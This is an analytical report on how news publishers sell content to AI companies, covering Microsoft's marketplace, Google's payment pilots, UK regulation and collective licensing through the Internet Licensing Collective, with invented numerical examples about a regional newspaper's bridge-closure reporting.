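Getting clean, current text matters to a buyer as much as getting permission to use it. In an example with invented prices, the delivery company's assistant makes ten thousand searches a month through a reseller that charges $5 per thousand, so the company pays $50. If the newspaper sells only permission to use its article, for another $50, the company's bill doubles and its assistant works no better. If a marketplace instead delivers the text and the permission together for $50, the company gets a legal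 supply for what it already spends.

Publishers have an advantage here because they already hold the text in clean form and know when they have changed it. Cloudflare found that more than half of well-behaved crawling goes to unchanged pages, which suggests a direct feed could save considerable effort. Publishers' disadvantage is that a marketplace can deliver only content from those who have joined, while the reseller can search much of the open web. The delivery company could miss a road closure if the newspaper that reported it hasn't joined.

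### Does the buyer need this article?

Even an AI company willing to pay may not need any particular newspaper. According to Pachal, Brian Morrissey, who writes about the media business at The Rebooting, suggests that AI companies have bought so little because most content, like pancake recipes, isn't unique enough for a buyer to need more than one version.

The same argument applies to the dates of the bridge closure, which three news organizations reported. If the newspaper charges 0.5 cents for them, the television station can charge 0.4 cents and take all the business. The newspaper can then drop its price to 0.3 cents. The price keeps falling until it barely covers the cost of sending the text.

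The newspaper's investigation into the faulty repairs stays exclusive only briefly, because copyright protects its wording but does not stop a rival from repeating the facts. An exclusive story may therefore sell for a good price when it is published but for very little two days later.

Morrissey's argument explains low prices for single articles well, but it doesn't show that journalism as a whole is worth little to AI companies. An assistant that answers news questions needs thousands of new facts a day, and somebody has to find out each of them. It can still get the closure dates elsewhere if one newspaper withdraws, but not if all three do and the city has posted nothing. Publishers who sell separately are each paid as if the others' reporting would still be available.

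Woahn gives a different reason to doubt AI companies as customers, arguing that they cannot afford to buy. A company that has built a good training collection reuses it for several generations of models. Competitors in China train on unlicensed text, which limits what anyone else will pay, and the leading models have already been trained on most of the useful public text. On this view, the licences of recent years came out of "strategic budgets, competitive signaling, and investor subsidy" and won't become steady income. Woahn expects steadier demand for content used to answer questions, paid for mainly by the people and institutions that pay for content today. Woahn's company, Cashmere, helps publishers sell to these buyers, so Woahn has a commercial interest in the argument.

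The part about training is persuasive, but the part about affordability is less so. Anthropic's expected cloud bill alone is far larger than what OpenAI pays News Corp. Companies that spend on that scale could afford much more journalism, though they would need a reason to buy it.

### What a licence adds

Microsoft says licensed content improves answers, but gives no figures. A licence also gives the buyer some protection from being sued, and the value of that protection depends heavily on the buyer. Suppose the delivery company would pay $600 a year for licensed articles, and a lawsuit would cost it $1 million. The licence pays for itself if it lowers the yearly risk of a suit by at least six in ten thousand. For a small company that no publisher has heard of, the risk may never have been that high. A large bank has more money to lose and employs lawyers who look out for this kind of risk.

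Several publishers are already suing OpenAI, and a licence from one does not stop the others from suing. A licence to ground future answers in a publisher's content also does not settle a complaint about past training. Unless a court changes the terms for everyone, each licence gives a large AI company only a little legal protection.

### Factiva and business customers

The best-documented demand comes from businesses that use AI rather than companies that build it. Dow Jones's Factiva has long sold articles to companies for research. Before adding AI summaries in November 2024, Dow Jones had to ask its suppliers for permission and reached agreements with nearly 4,000 of them, according to Nieman Lab's *Dow Jones negotiates AI usage agreements with nearly 4,000 news publishers* (2024). Dow Jones announced that the number had passed 8,000 by 20 January 2026. The new suppliers included The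 Atlantic, The Globe and Mail, McClatchy and USA Today Co., according to PPC Land (2026).

One such customer might be a bank considering a $5 million loan to the contractor that repaired the bridge. An analyst asks for a summary of the contractor's record, and the summary draws on and cites the regional newspaper's investigation. The bank learns that the last repairs failed. The newspaper would have to charge $25 per answer for that investigation, which was too much for a driver's question but is negligible beside a $5 million loan.

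But there are far fewer banks than drivers. If 40 lenders and insurers asked about the contractor and each answer brought in $25, the newspaper would receive at most $1,000 towards an investigation that cost $50,000. Business customers can make an article valuable, but most local journalism will have few of them. Trade magazines and financial newspapers are much better placed to attract them.

Other publishers are selling to the same kind of customer. In August 2026, Reuters put its archive, which goes back to 1987, on the marketplace of Snowflake, a company that stores and analyses business data, so that customers could build AI tools with it (Roush, 2026, *Reuters is making its news content available on AI app*). In December, Digital Content Next, a trade association for publishers, cited Factiva as proof that AI products can respect publishers' rights and pay them (Newsroom America, 2026,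 *Dow Jones' Factiva Shows AI Can Be Built on Journalism's Value*).

Factiva shows that such a product can work. But its customers were paying for news before AI summaries existed, so Dow Jones only had to extend an existing business. Companies that offer free chatbots have to find the money for content elsewhere. The number of sources also measures what Factiva can sell, not what publishers earn from it. And business customers do not always choose the licensed supplier, since some investment firms buy from companies that resell scraped pages.

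### Which large AI companies buy

Microsoft is the only large AI company publicly known to buy news through a content marketplace, and it owns that marketplace. Yahoo, the marketplace's only named outside customer, uses other companies' models.

| Company | Buys news through a content marketplace | Other payments to publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes, through PCM for Copilot | One-off deals |
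| OpenAI | None known | One-off deals |
| Meta | None known | One-off deals |
| Amazon | None known | One-off deals |
| Mistral | None known | A one-off deal with Agence France-Presse |
| Google | None known | One-off deals and two pilots of its own |
| Perplexity | None known | Revenue-sharing agreements |
| Anthropic | None known | Agreements with authors and academic publishers |

Cloudflare has not named the crawlers that pay through its service, so one of these companies could be buying content without disclosing it. It seems unlikely that any of them is buying much, because Cloudflare would have good reason to advertise it.

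Woahn writes that Anthropic has "begrudgingly" struck agreements with authors and academic publishers, but mentions none with a news publisher. Woahn also names Baidu, Alibaba and DeepSeek among the Chinese developers whose models were trained on large amounts of unlicensed material.

A company can both buy content and scrape it, as Meta does by paying some publishers while its crawlers visit the sites of many others. News Corp's chief executive, Robert Thomson, praised a recent licence with Meta as more than "purely transactional" and warned that other firms were scraping News Corp's content illegally, according to TheWrap's *News Corp. Negotiating More AI Deals as It Touts Content Value*. Across DataDome's network, requests from one Meta crawler grew 74 percent in a single quarter, and requests from another grew 163 percent.

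### What Google says it will pay for

Publishers depend on Google for readers, and it has begun to pay some of them under its own rules. Digiday's *Google has drawn its AI payment lines* reports that Roxanne Carter, Google's head of public policy for copyright, told British lawmakers the company does not believe it needs a licence to train on pages outside a paywall, because it regards training as statistical analysis. She said it will pay for access to things it can't simply crawl, such as archives, separate datasets and work whose owners have opted out of training.

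Google takes the same view in a policy paper quoted by Press Gazette, describing deals for "specialised, non-public" content as the most likely to last. By that reasoning, the regional newspaper would earn nothing from its bridge article if anyone can read it online, but it might earn money from its photographs and back issues from the 1950s if it never put them on the web. This may frustrate publishers who spent twenty years making their work easy to find.

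Google also separates AI answers that name or link to a source, which it calls expressive, from answers that do not. It argues that only the first kind might be subject to copyright and require payment. Oddly, this means that a newspaper may have a claim if Google summarizes the investigation and credits it, but not if Google leaves out the credit, which makes readers even less likely to visit the newspaper's site. Copyright normally depends on whether someone has copied protected expression, and leaving out the author's name is not usually a defence.

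Danielle Coffey, who heads the publishers' group News/Media Alliance, told Digiday that the matter was "a question of legality, not preference". At the time, Google would not call AI Overviews a use of journalism that it should pay for. It has since started paying some publishers for that use, though only as a test.

### The AI contribution pilot

In this test, Google pays publishers when it judges that their content has "significantly" contributed to answers in Gemini, AI Overviews or AI Mode, its conversational search. Publishers that join get an extra panel in Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners. The panel shows a monthly earnings figure but doesn't explain how Google calculated it, according to Davies and Guaglione. Publishers can leave at any time. The scheme has appealed more to small and medium-sized publishers than to large ones, and extends well beyond news.

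Google was paying about 100 publishers in September 2026, according to The Information's *Google Is Paying About 100 Digital Publishers for AI Overviews*. *Google tests AI payments to publishers, but payouts vary widely* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that one early participant was still on pace to earn more than $1 million a year and that another publisher had received between $50,000 and $60,000. Some payments totaled less than $1,000 over several months. Several small and medium-sized publishers said the payments equaled roughly 0.1 percent of their advertising revenue.

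If the regional newspaper earns $10 million a year from advertising, the pilot's 0.1 percent would be $10,000. Suppose $4 million of that advertising depends on visitors from Google. A study of eight British publishing groups, also cited by Abu-Fadel, found that visits from Google fell 7.1 percent in one quarter. A lasting fall of that size would cost the newspaper about $284,000 a year, or 28 times the pilot payment. AI answers may not have caused the whole decline, but payments this small would replace very little of the revenue lost with those readers.

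Content on subjects with keen audiences and little competing coverage, such as anime and gaming, tends to earn more. This fits Morrissey's argument. If Google pays for what an article adds, it should pay far more for the only explanation of an obscure game than for the fifth report of the bridge's closing dates. Google hasn't published its formula, however, so the pattern comes from what publishers told reporters.

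Critics told Davies and Guaglione that the pilot looked like a "legal fig leaf". Google could tell a court or a regulator that it pays publishers whose work matters and that they joined freely. It could also cite the tiny sums as evidence that most articles are worth little, even though Google chose how to measure their worth. The suspicion is reasonable, but the payments could also hurt Google's defence in a fair-use case because they are some evidence that a market for grounding rights exists. Google describes the pilot as an early test of how best to reward high-quality content, which could be true even if the critics are right.

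### The News AI pilot

Google's other programme is for news organizations and began with features in Google News. Google's *Supporting the web with new features and partnerships* described AI-written overviews of articles on participating publications' pages, along with audio briefings, all with credit and links. The Associated Press and others also supply current information to Gemini. By 15 October 2026 the programme had more than 400 publications, according to Google's *400 publications are now partnering with us on our News AI pilot* (2026). *Who's suing AI and who's signing latest* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that CNN and the British newspaper group Reach were among the latest to join.

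The rights that Google wants in return are less clear. In June, The Information reported, citing one unnamed source, that Google was asking participants for broad rights that could include training its models. Google also planned to end the annual fees it pays publishers for appearing in Google News, so publishers that stayed out of the pilot would eventually lose that money, according to PYMNTS's *Google Tells News Publishers to Share Content for AI Training* (2026). In its reply, Google mentioned working with publishers to find "more engaged audiences" but did not address training. In October it acknowledged paying for the delivery and use of articles "to develop new AI features", according to MediaPost's *Google Pays News Publishers For Content, Expands AI Pilot* (2026). That phrase could cover training, or only the overviews and briefings.

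If the June report is right, Google may be getting training rights without paying for them separately. It would pay a publisher one fee for a bundle of rights, and could keep saying that it owes nothing for training on the open web. A publisher that already relies on the Google News fee would find the bundle hard to refuse.

| | AI contribution pilot | News AI pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | About 100 publishers of many kinds | More than 400 news publications |
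| What Google pays for | A significant contribution to an AI answer | Delivery of articles and their use in AI features |
| Amount | Varies with Google's measure of contribution | Not public |
| Training rights | Not reported as a condition | Reportedly sought |

Neither programme is a content marketplace. Google is the only buyer in both, and publishers cannot use them to sell to anyone else.

### What regulators have required of Google

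For most of this period, a publisher could keep an article out of AI Overviews only by leaving Google search altogether or by marking the article so that Google showed no excerpt. A Google executive warned in 2019 that showing only titles, URLs and small images would cut clicks by 45 percent, according to Digiday. A publisher that needs those clicks can't easily refuse, so it is in a weak position to ask for money.

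On 3 June 2026, Britain's competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), required Google to let publishers keep their content out of AI features in search, and separately out of fine-tuning, a later stage of training that adjusts an existing model. Google must also credit publishers with clear links in AI-generated results. According to the British Copyright Council, it must also give publishers data on how people engage with their material in these features. Later that month, the CMA required Google to rank results fairly, including in AI Overviews.

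Google has nine months, until early March 2027, to comply with the June publisher rules. It first offered the opt-out controls to some British website owners and said it would extend them worldwide after testing, according to Mediaweek's *UK publishers win Google AI search opt-out*. It also said opting out would not affect a site's ranking in ordinary search results.

The rules do not require Google to pay anyone. They give the regional newspaper the right to refuse, which it needs before it can bargain. But if it refuses alone, Google can still answer the driver from the television station's report. The CMA has said it will bring forward work on a "fair exchange of value" if needed, so payment may come later. The regulator can use Google's compliance reports to see whether the opt-out has improved publishers' position.

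The European Commission's antitrust investigation of Google covers both compensation for publishers and whether they can refuse AI use of their content without losing their place in search, according to Abu-Fadel. At the start of October 2026, the investigation was still open and had not led to any order requiring Google to pay publishers or offer them an opt-out.

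## What do publishers fear about marketplaces run by tech giants?

Publishers' fears come mostly from their experience with Google, which spent two decades sending them readers and selling their advertising space. US courts have found Google to be an illegal monopolist in both search and advertising technology. No publisher in PCM is known to have complained publicly about Microsoft's conduct there.

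### Gatekeeping

In February David Buttle told Digiday that Microsoft might become a gatekeeper, a company that publishers have to go through to reach AI buyers. If it did, he said, the "temptation and shareholder pressure" to use that position in ways that hurt publishers would be "immense".

Suppose most AI developers bought their news through Microsoft's marketplace, PCM, and a regional newspaper earned a tenth of its income there. If Microsoft raised its fee, the newspaper would probably pay, because leaving would cost it more. The next year it would probably accept a narrower definition of a paid use. Buttle called Google's treatment of publishers over decades "death-by-a-thousand-cuts". He thinks Google could not run AI Overviews as it does if publishers had somewhere else to distribute their work.

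A commentator at Glide Publishing Platform, which sells software to publishers, had the same worry in September 2025, when news of PCM first came out. The commentator imagined Microsoft on trial for monopoly in ten years, but added that "at least someone would be paying us."

Microsoft has already changed the terms for one group of companies that relied on it. For years it sold Bing's search results to small search engines and later to AI companies. From August 2025, those customers had to use its grounding service, which runs on Microsoft's own cloud. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Microsoft's Monopoly on Bing Search Data* (2025), the price rose from between $10 and $25 per thousand queries to $35. The case is only indirect evidence, because these companies were buying search data from Microsoft, whereas publishers sell to it. But they had few alternatives, and Buttle fears publishers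 could end up in the same position.

### Google's advertising technology as a precedent

When a reader opens the bridge article, the newspaper has a fraction of a second to sell the advertising space beside it. The newspaper's ad server chooses which ad to show, an exchange runs an auction for the space, and a buying tool bids on behalf of advertisers. Google owned a leading product of each kind. Its ad server was DFP, which it acquired with DoubleClick in 2008, its exchange was AdX, and its buying tool was AdWords. Google therefore worked for both the newspaper and the shops that wanted to advertise, and ran the auction between them.

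Google also linked the products. AdWords sent most of its bids to AdX, and AdX gave live bids only to publishers that used DFP, Google's ad server. A newspaper that wanted money from AdWords advertisers had little choice but to use DFP too.

Google's auction rules then favoured its own exchange, AdX. Suppose a rival exchange offered $2.00 for a thousand views of the space. Under a policy called Last Look, AdX could see that offer before bidding and win at $2.01, even if its advertiser would have paid $3.00. Under First Look, AdX could buy the space before other exchanges could bid. The newspaper might have demanded a higher minimum price from AdX than from its rivals, but Google's Unified Pricing Rules later banned that.

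In April 2025, Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google held illegal monopolies in ad servers and ad exchanges for open-web display advertising and had unlawfully tied the two together, according to Digiday's *Everything you need to know about the closing stages*. She rejected a claim about advertisers' buying tools. The law firm Jenner & Block's analysis, *U.S. et al. v. Google LLC*, notes that she considered Google's whole strategy and its combined effect on competition. That approach suits complaints like Buttle's, in which no single change does decisive harm.

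Brinkema decided on remedies in September 2026. She suggested that publishers had suffered most from the monopoly, according to *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* (Montoya, 2026), but she did not make Google sell AdX or DFP. Google must instead connect both to Prebid's open-source auction software, send AdX's live bids to rival ad servers, share data and stop favouring itself in bidding. The orders last six years, not the fifteen the government had asked for, and Brinkema rejected nearly all the proposed protections against retaliation.

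The Department of Justice (2026) called this "substantial relief", but Macpherson (2026), in *The Google Ad Tech Remedies Matter to You, Too*, expected Google to keep control of the market. Either way, more than eighteen years had passed since Google bought DoubleClick, so publishers have good reason to worry about a new marketplace's rules before it becomes powerful.

Content marketplaces resemble Google's advertising arrangement when the operator also controls a large buyer and can see what both sides offer. Microsoft's conflict is more direct in one respect, because it buys articles for Copilot with its own money and saves when prices are lower. Google bid with advertisers' money and took a percentage, so higher prices could increase its income.

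The comparison is weaker in other respects. A newspaper can sell each advertising space only once, but it can sell the bridge article through PCM, TollBit and Cloudflare on the same day. It also doesn't need Microsoft's software to publish the article, whereas it sells advertising through an ad server that is hard to replace. Google controlled access to a huge number of advertisers, while PCM has two known buyers. Microsoft will have little power over publishers until many more AI companies buy through PCM.

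Competition among marketplaces is the best answer to the fear of a gatekeeper, and Buttle himself wants several of them. Time's Mark Howard welcomed Amazon's plan for the same reason. Microsoft says that publishers keep ownership of their articles and set the terms, so a publisher that dislikes PCM should be able to leave and sell elsewhere.

Several competing marketplaces would help publishers much less if each large buyer used only one. If Copilot bought only through PCM and Alexa only through an Amazon marketplace, a newspaper that wanted both customers would have to join both marketplaces, and neither operator would need to offer it better terms. Economists call this a competitive bottleneck. Publishers faced one with AdX because they could not easily reach AdWords advertisers any other way.

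Large technology companies could also buy the start-ups that now offer publishers an alternative, Courtney Radsch warns in her Brookings commentary. Radsch directs the Center for Journalism and Liberty at the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies. Cloudflare has already bought one such start-up, Human Native. Cloudflare is smaller than Microsoft, but about 20 percent of internet traffic passes through its network, Radsch said in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Licensing Markets and Platform Power* (2026).

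### Microsoft as operator, buyer and competitor

Microsoft runs PCM, buys articles there for Copilot, and competes with the sellers for readers. Suppose the regional newspaper charges $5 per thousand uses. Microsoft could see from its records that two of the newspaper's other customers have just stopped buying and that the television station charges $3. It could then offer the newspaper $2 per thousand uses in Copilot, and the newspaper would have to respond without that information.

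Nobody has reported Microsoft using marketplace records when it buys content for Copilot. Microsoft could reduce the risk by keeping those records from the staff who buy the content, but it has not announced such a rule.

The competition for readers is much better documented, because Microsoft measured it. *Microsoft measured Copilot cutting publisher clicks by up to 94%* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the publishers suing OpenAI and Microsoft refiled a court brief on 17 September 2026 with most of its blacked-out passages restored. One passage gave Microsoft's comparison of each website's click-through rate (how often people click a link they see) in Bing's ordinary web search and in Bing Chat, the chatbot later renamed Copilot.

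| Websites | How much lower the click-through rate was in Bing Chat |
|---|---|
| The New York Times | 87 to 93 percent |
| Daily News titles | 83 to 91 percent |
| Ziff Davis | 51 to 94 percent |

If 100 of every 1,000 people who saw a Times link in Bing search clicked it, a 90 percent fall would leave 10. The 94 percent fall is the largest for any Ziff Davis site, so it isn't typical of all publishers.

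It also doesn't mean that a publisher lost 94 percent of its readers, because Microsoft sends publishers far fewer visitors than Google does, and people ask chatbots some questions they would never have typed into a search engine. The brief also cites a Microsoft survey in which 37.2 percent of Copilot respondents said they would otherwise have used ordinary web search. If that share applied to questions, a thousand Copilot questions would replace 372 searches. At 100 clicks per thousand searches, those would have produced about 37 clicks, whereas Copilot produced 10. By this rough estimate, publishers would lose 27 of the 37 clicks, or about 73 percent, which is still a very large loss.

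In its defence, Microsoft told the court that 59,545 of 8.2 million Copilot chats, or about 0.7 percent, shared at least 16 words with the plaintiffs' news content, according to *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (Abu-Fadel, 2026). The figure is relevant to whether Copilot copies publishers' wording, but not to the complaint about lost readers. If Copilot tells a driver in its own words that the bridge is closed until September, the driver still has no reason to visit the newspaper's site.

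Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, acknowledged in testimony that chatbots had given people information they would once have gone to the source for, according to *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* (Davies and Guaglione, 2026). He also testified that anyone who wants to use paywalled content should license it, as Rijo reported. Another Microsoft executive warned of a "doom loop" that would damage both the company's models and the web.

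Microsoft therefore has a reason to keep publishers in business, which is a fair reply to the suspicion that it wants to squeeze them and helps explain why it built PCM. But every AI company benefits if newspapers survive, and each would prefer that the others paid for it. So Microsoft could sincerely want a healthy press and still try to pay as little as possible for the bridge article.

### Dependence

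In *Same Gatekeepers, New Tollbooths*, Radsch and Karina Montoya argue that publishers are in a "double bind". AI products take away their readers, so publishers need licensing income, but the companies that make those products increasingly control the marketplaces where publishers can earn it. The report draws on more than 35 interviews and consultations with publishers, creators and licensing start-ups, according to the Open Markets Institute's *Landmark New Report Warns That A Flawed AI Content Market is Accelerating*. Radsch makes the same argument in the commentary, so the two are not independent evidence for it.

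There is good evidence that publishers are losing readers. *Mapping publisher value in the AI marketplace* (Price, 2026) summarizes the report's figures, several of which come from TollBit. During 2025, the click-through rate from AI products fell from 8.8 percent to 1.3 percent for publishers with one-off deals, and from 0.8 percent to 0.27 percent for those without. Publishers with deals still had a higher rate, but the deals did not protect them from the decline. OpenAI's crawlers fetched about 1,700 pages for every visitor OpenAI sent to a publisher, and Anthropic's fetched about 73,000.

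The claim about control is harder to support. Radsch puts Google and Microsoft at both ends of the business, but publishers mainly blame Google for lost search traffic, and Google has its own payment schemes but no content marketplace. Microsoft has a marketplace, but its search engine and chatbot account for much less of the traffic. The double bind would be much worse if Google opened a marketplace or if publishers came to rely on PCM for a substantial part of their income, but neither has happened yet.

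Many publishers are also less desperate for new income than the search figures alone suggest. Average weekly page views across Chartbeat's publishers fell only 6 percent between 2024 and 2025, which Axios considered normal, according to its *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026). Direct visits and links within publishers' own sites made up for part of the lost search traffic, more so at larger publishers than at small ones.

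MediaJustice (2026), a report by an advocacy group, argues that revenue sharing, cloud services and AI tools from Microsoft, Amazon and Apple make newsrooms more dependent on these companies, and that newsrooms relying on technology companies' money are less likely to investigate them. It compares these newsrooms to newspapers in the 1960s that depended on cigarette advertising and were slow to report the dangers of smoking. The concern is reasonable, but there is no public evidence that publishers in Microsoft's marketplace (PCM) have softened their coverage of the company.

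### Undisclosed fees and usage data

Content marketplaces already have some of the secrecy that publishers fear. Microsoft has not disclosed how much it might charge for access, Cloudflare does not publish the share it keeps, and most publishers cannot check how an AI company uses their articles after fetching them.

Publicly known revenue shares vary widely. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that TollBit takes nothing from publishers, while ProRata keeps half. The comparison is a little unfair to ProRata, which also has to pay for running a search engine.

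Radsch also warned against marketplaces taking a 30 percent cut, which she compared with the cuts taken by Apple's and Google's app stores, Google's advertising business and Spotify. That is a lot for a newspaper to give up, but it does not prove that a marketplace is a monopoly, since Spotify competes with several other music services. A better test is whether a publisher could easily switch to a cheaper marketplace with the same buyers.

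Large platforms can run a payment system that outsiders cannot check. According to AdExchanger's *On neutral ground*, YouTube relies entirely on its own systems to count an estimated 5 to 8 billion content interactions a day and share revenue with about three million channels. The column favours independent settlement and payments that both sides can verify. YouTube's example suggests, however, that many people will accept a company's own count if it pays them enough.

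Marketplaces may still give publishers more information than one-off deals do. Radsch writes that publishers negotiate private deals "blind", without knowing how often AI companies use their work, and she considers marketplaces' reports a real improvement. The secrecy is well documented, but there is no public evidence that a marketplace operator has used it to underpay publishers.

### Low prices and weaker legal claims

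In her Brookings commentary, Radsch expects early prices and fees to be hard to change once the industry gets used to them. If the first hundred newspapers accept half a cent per use, the next thousand will find it hard to ask for five cents. Buttle told the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism that the news industry is fragmented, while the buyers are "a handful of players with endless resources" who can shape new markets to suit themselves (*When it comes to AI companies*).

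Nobody outside PCM knows its prices, so outsiders can't tell whether they are already too low. Negotiating later would probably not raise the price much for articles that buyers can easily replace.

Marketplace sales, like other licences, help publishers argue against fair use in lawsuits, but low prices could reduce what they recover if they win. Suppose the regional newspaper sells ten thousand uses of the bridge article for $50. An AI company that made the same number of uses without permission could argue that it owes $50 in lost licence fees. In the US, owners who registered their copyrights in time can partly avoid this problem by asking instead for statutory damages, which can reach $150,000 per work if the infringement was wilful.

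Radsch also objects to pricing grounding separately from training, as PCM does, because a system cannot write a grounded answer without a trained model. She fears that publishers who treat a payment for grounding as final will give up larger, undecided legal claims over training. She also suggests that each answer may infringe copyright again because it uses the trained model. If a court agreed, publishers might avoid the three-year limit on bringing a claim. Radsch is not a lawyer, and no court is known to have accepted the theory.

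A publisher that licenses its content for grounding would normally give up claims over past training only if the contract said so. A small newspaper that accepts a standard contract with a click might miss a waiver that a large publisher's lawyers would catch. Microsoft has not published its PCM contract, so it is unclear whether it includes such a waiver.

### Local and small publishers

Local newspapers, regional broadcasters, ethnic and indigenous media, and publishers in languages other than English are largely absent from AI licensing, according to Price. PCM began with eight publishers, all invited. OpenAI has agreements with about 35 publishers, and Perplexity's programme has about 20. Radsch told The Capitol Forum that OpenAI has only a couple of people negotiating with publishers, so it could not sign thousands of local newspapers one by one.

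The same problem may affect AI companies. ProMarket's *Content licensing agreements will concentrate markets without standardized access* (2025) argues that a company with richer data can pull ahead of its rivals, and that newcomers then lack the users and data to catch up. A start-up that cannot afford a deal with News Corp would have a better chance if it could buy a few articles at a time from many publishers.

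Marketplaces are supposed to help with both problems. Business Report described them as promising smaller publishers "a more level playing field", and a standard contract would cost less than five thousand negotiations. The exclusion in PCM's pilot need not be permanent. According to Radsch, a Danish collective representing 99 percent of the country's publishers has joined ProRata, which is some evidence that wider membership is possible.

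Admission might not bring local newspapers much money, though. People ask ChatGPT about local news a million times a week, according to Digiday. If OpenAI paid half a cent for each answer, the total would be $5,000 a week, or $260,000 a year. A thousand local newspapers sharing that equally would get $260 each a year. Radsch wants lawmakers to require AI licensing systems to include local media, but a newspaper's share couldn't pay for a reporter unless the price per answer or the number of questions were far higher.

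## Would collective licensing give publishers more bargaining power?

In a marketplace, a regional newspaper and a television station that both report the dates of a bridge closure can undercut each other's price for that information. Collective licensing prevents this because one body licenses many owners' works for a single fee and divides the money by agreed rules. The buyer pays the same whichever outlet it uses, so neither outlet gains by charging less.

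Suppose the dates are worth $900 to an AI company, and three outlets, including a television station, have them. If the outlets negotiate together, they could ask for nearly $900. But if the television station stays out, the other two lose most of their leverage because the company could buy the dates from the station instead. A collective's power therefore depends on how much of the supply it controls and whether buyers can get the same articles without paying.

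### Why songs are easier to count

The model for collective licensing comes from music. *Collective Representation for the Internet*, from the RSL Collective, cites ASCAP and BMI, American bodies that pool songwriters' rights into "a single, indispensable offering". A radio station buys a blanket licence covering everything in a body's catalogue, and that body divides the fees largely according to what stations play.

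Collective licensing can bring in large sums. The Mechanical Licensing Collective, a newer American body that collects royalties from streaming services, has distributed more than $3 billion to songwriters and publishers (The MLC, *The Mechanical Licensing Collective has Distributed $3BN+ to Songwriters and Publishers*, 2026). But Congress created the licence it administers and a public board sets the rates, while news publishers have no such law.

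Uses of a song are also easier to count than uses of an article, because each play is one event involving one recording. An AI answer might take a date from one article and a quotation from another, and use a third only to check the date. The rules on payment for copying differ too. A singer who records someone else's song still owes the songwriter, whereas a television station owes nothing for repeating a newspaper's findings in its own words.

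### The Internet Licensing Collective and Yahoo

The RSL Collective relaunched on 12 November 2026 as the Internet Licensing Collective (ILC), a nonprofit with more than 3,000 media brands, content owners and publishing platforms, according to *The Internet Licensing Collective Pays Publisher For AI Usage* (Schwartz, 2026). It grew out of the RSL standard for posting licence terms. Its first licensee was Yahoo, for the search engine Scout.

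Publishers can join the ILC for free, choose which licences to take part in and keep any deals they already have. The ILC keeps its running costs to 10 percent or less, according to *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー* (久遠, 2026). Before the relaunch, its head of partnerships, John Boyden, said that a publisher could join one month and leave the next, and that publishers who could get a better deal directly "should do that" (Veseling, 2026, *RSL’s AI-use compensation plan for news*).

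Doug Leeds, the ILC's co-founder, told Guaglione that Yahoo pays a blanket fee that depends on "demand-side revenue", and that the percentage rises as that revenue grows. Leeds said this lets new companies enter the market.

Leeds would not say how much Yahoo pays. Neither the percentage nor the definition of demand-side revenue is public, though the term presumably means what Scout earns from advertisers or customers. The definition could matter a lot because Yahoo also uses the technology behind Scout in its mail, news, finance and sports services, as Axios reported. If an AI summary keeps someone reading Yahoo Finance, the advertisements on that page may or may not count towards the fee.

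Under the ILC's rules, a publisher's share of the money depends on how the AI product used its article (retrieval, grounding or display) and whether the product credited the publisher. In an example from Guaglione, a publisher might earn less when an AI product uses its article to check a fact than the Associated Press would when a product displays its detailed election results and credits it. The ILC is not known to have published how much weight each factor carries.

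An invented example shows how much the weights could matter. Suppose Scout earns $100,000 in a month, the fee is 10 percent, and the ILC has only three member publishers. The ILC keeps a tenth of the $10,000 fee and divides the other $9,000 among the three. Using an article to check a fact earns one point, displaying its information earns four, and a credit adds one.

| Publisher | How Scout used its articles | Points | Payment | Payment if display earned two points |
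|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regional newspaper | Displayed and credited in 200 answers | 1,000 | $2,250 | $1,929 |
| National newspaper | Displayed and credited in 400 answers | 2,000 | $4,500 | $3,857 |
| Television station | Checked a fact in 1,000 answers, without credit | 1,000 | $2,250 | $3,214 |

The television station earns 43 percent more from the same answers when display has the lower weight. Members of a collective no longer undercut each other, but they still have opposing interests when they write the rules.

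If Scout's revenue doubled and the rate rose to 15 percent, the fee would triple to $30,000, and the regional newspaper would get $6,750 under the original weights. If Scout answered twice as many questions without earning more, the three publishers would get nothing extra.

Yahoo controls the records of what happens inside Scout, but the ILC's 3,000 members can at least share the cost of an auditor.

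The deal shows that a collective can agree on a blanket licence with a buyer. It is weaker evidence of bargaining power, because Yahoo already had ties to the collective and was already buying articles through Microsoft's PCM. In April, Veseling listed Yahoo among the companies the collective represented. A licence with OpenAI or Google would be a much better test.

### The estimate of 15 to 35 percent

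On the day of the relaunch, the publishing analytics firm Mather Economics estimated that collective licensing could pay publishers between 15 and 35 percent of AI companies' revenue, and that the total could exceed the US display advertising market within three years. According to Guaglione, Mather used the current annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic and an economic model that includes scaling laws for training data. Guaglione does not say who commissioned the work, but 久遠 describes it as Mather's own analysis. Its release on the same day as the ILC's launch is a reason for some caution, whoever paid for it.

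A scaling law is a formula for how a model's errors fall as its developers add data or make the model larger. In a well-known version that DeepMind researchers published in 2022, the part of the error that depends on data is proportional to

D^(−0.28),

where D is the amount of training text. Suppose ten publishers each own a tenth of the text. If one withdraws, D falls to 0.9 of its old value and this part of the error rises by about 3 percent. If nine withdraw, it rises by about 91 percent, which is far more than nine times 3. Each publisher alone is nearly worthless to the developer, but nine acting together are not. This is the best theoretical argument for a collective, and Mather's model may rely on something similar.

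The percentage has to come from an assumption about how much an AI company would lose without the content and how much of that loss publishers could turn into a fee. The revenue figures only convert that percentage into dollars. The fee therefore depends mostly on whether the company would have to do without the content. Developers already have copies of old articles, and 3,000 media brands publish only part of what is on the web. If a company can keep training on unlicensed text, it has little reason to pay anything close to 15 percent.

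The estimate also relies on a formula for training data, so it does not show what content is worth in AI answers, which is the use Yahoo's licence pays for.

In April, Boyden had described "a $100 billion opportunity for publishers". If that meant $100 billion a year, AI companies would need annual revenue of about $286 billion at Mather's highest rate and $667 billion at its lowest. Spotify pays out roughly two thirds of its revenue for music, but music is most of what it sells. People also pay OpenAI and Anthropic to write code and edit documents, and will not easily accept that news accounts for a large part of the price.

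### The British scheme

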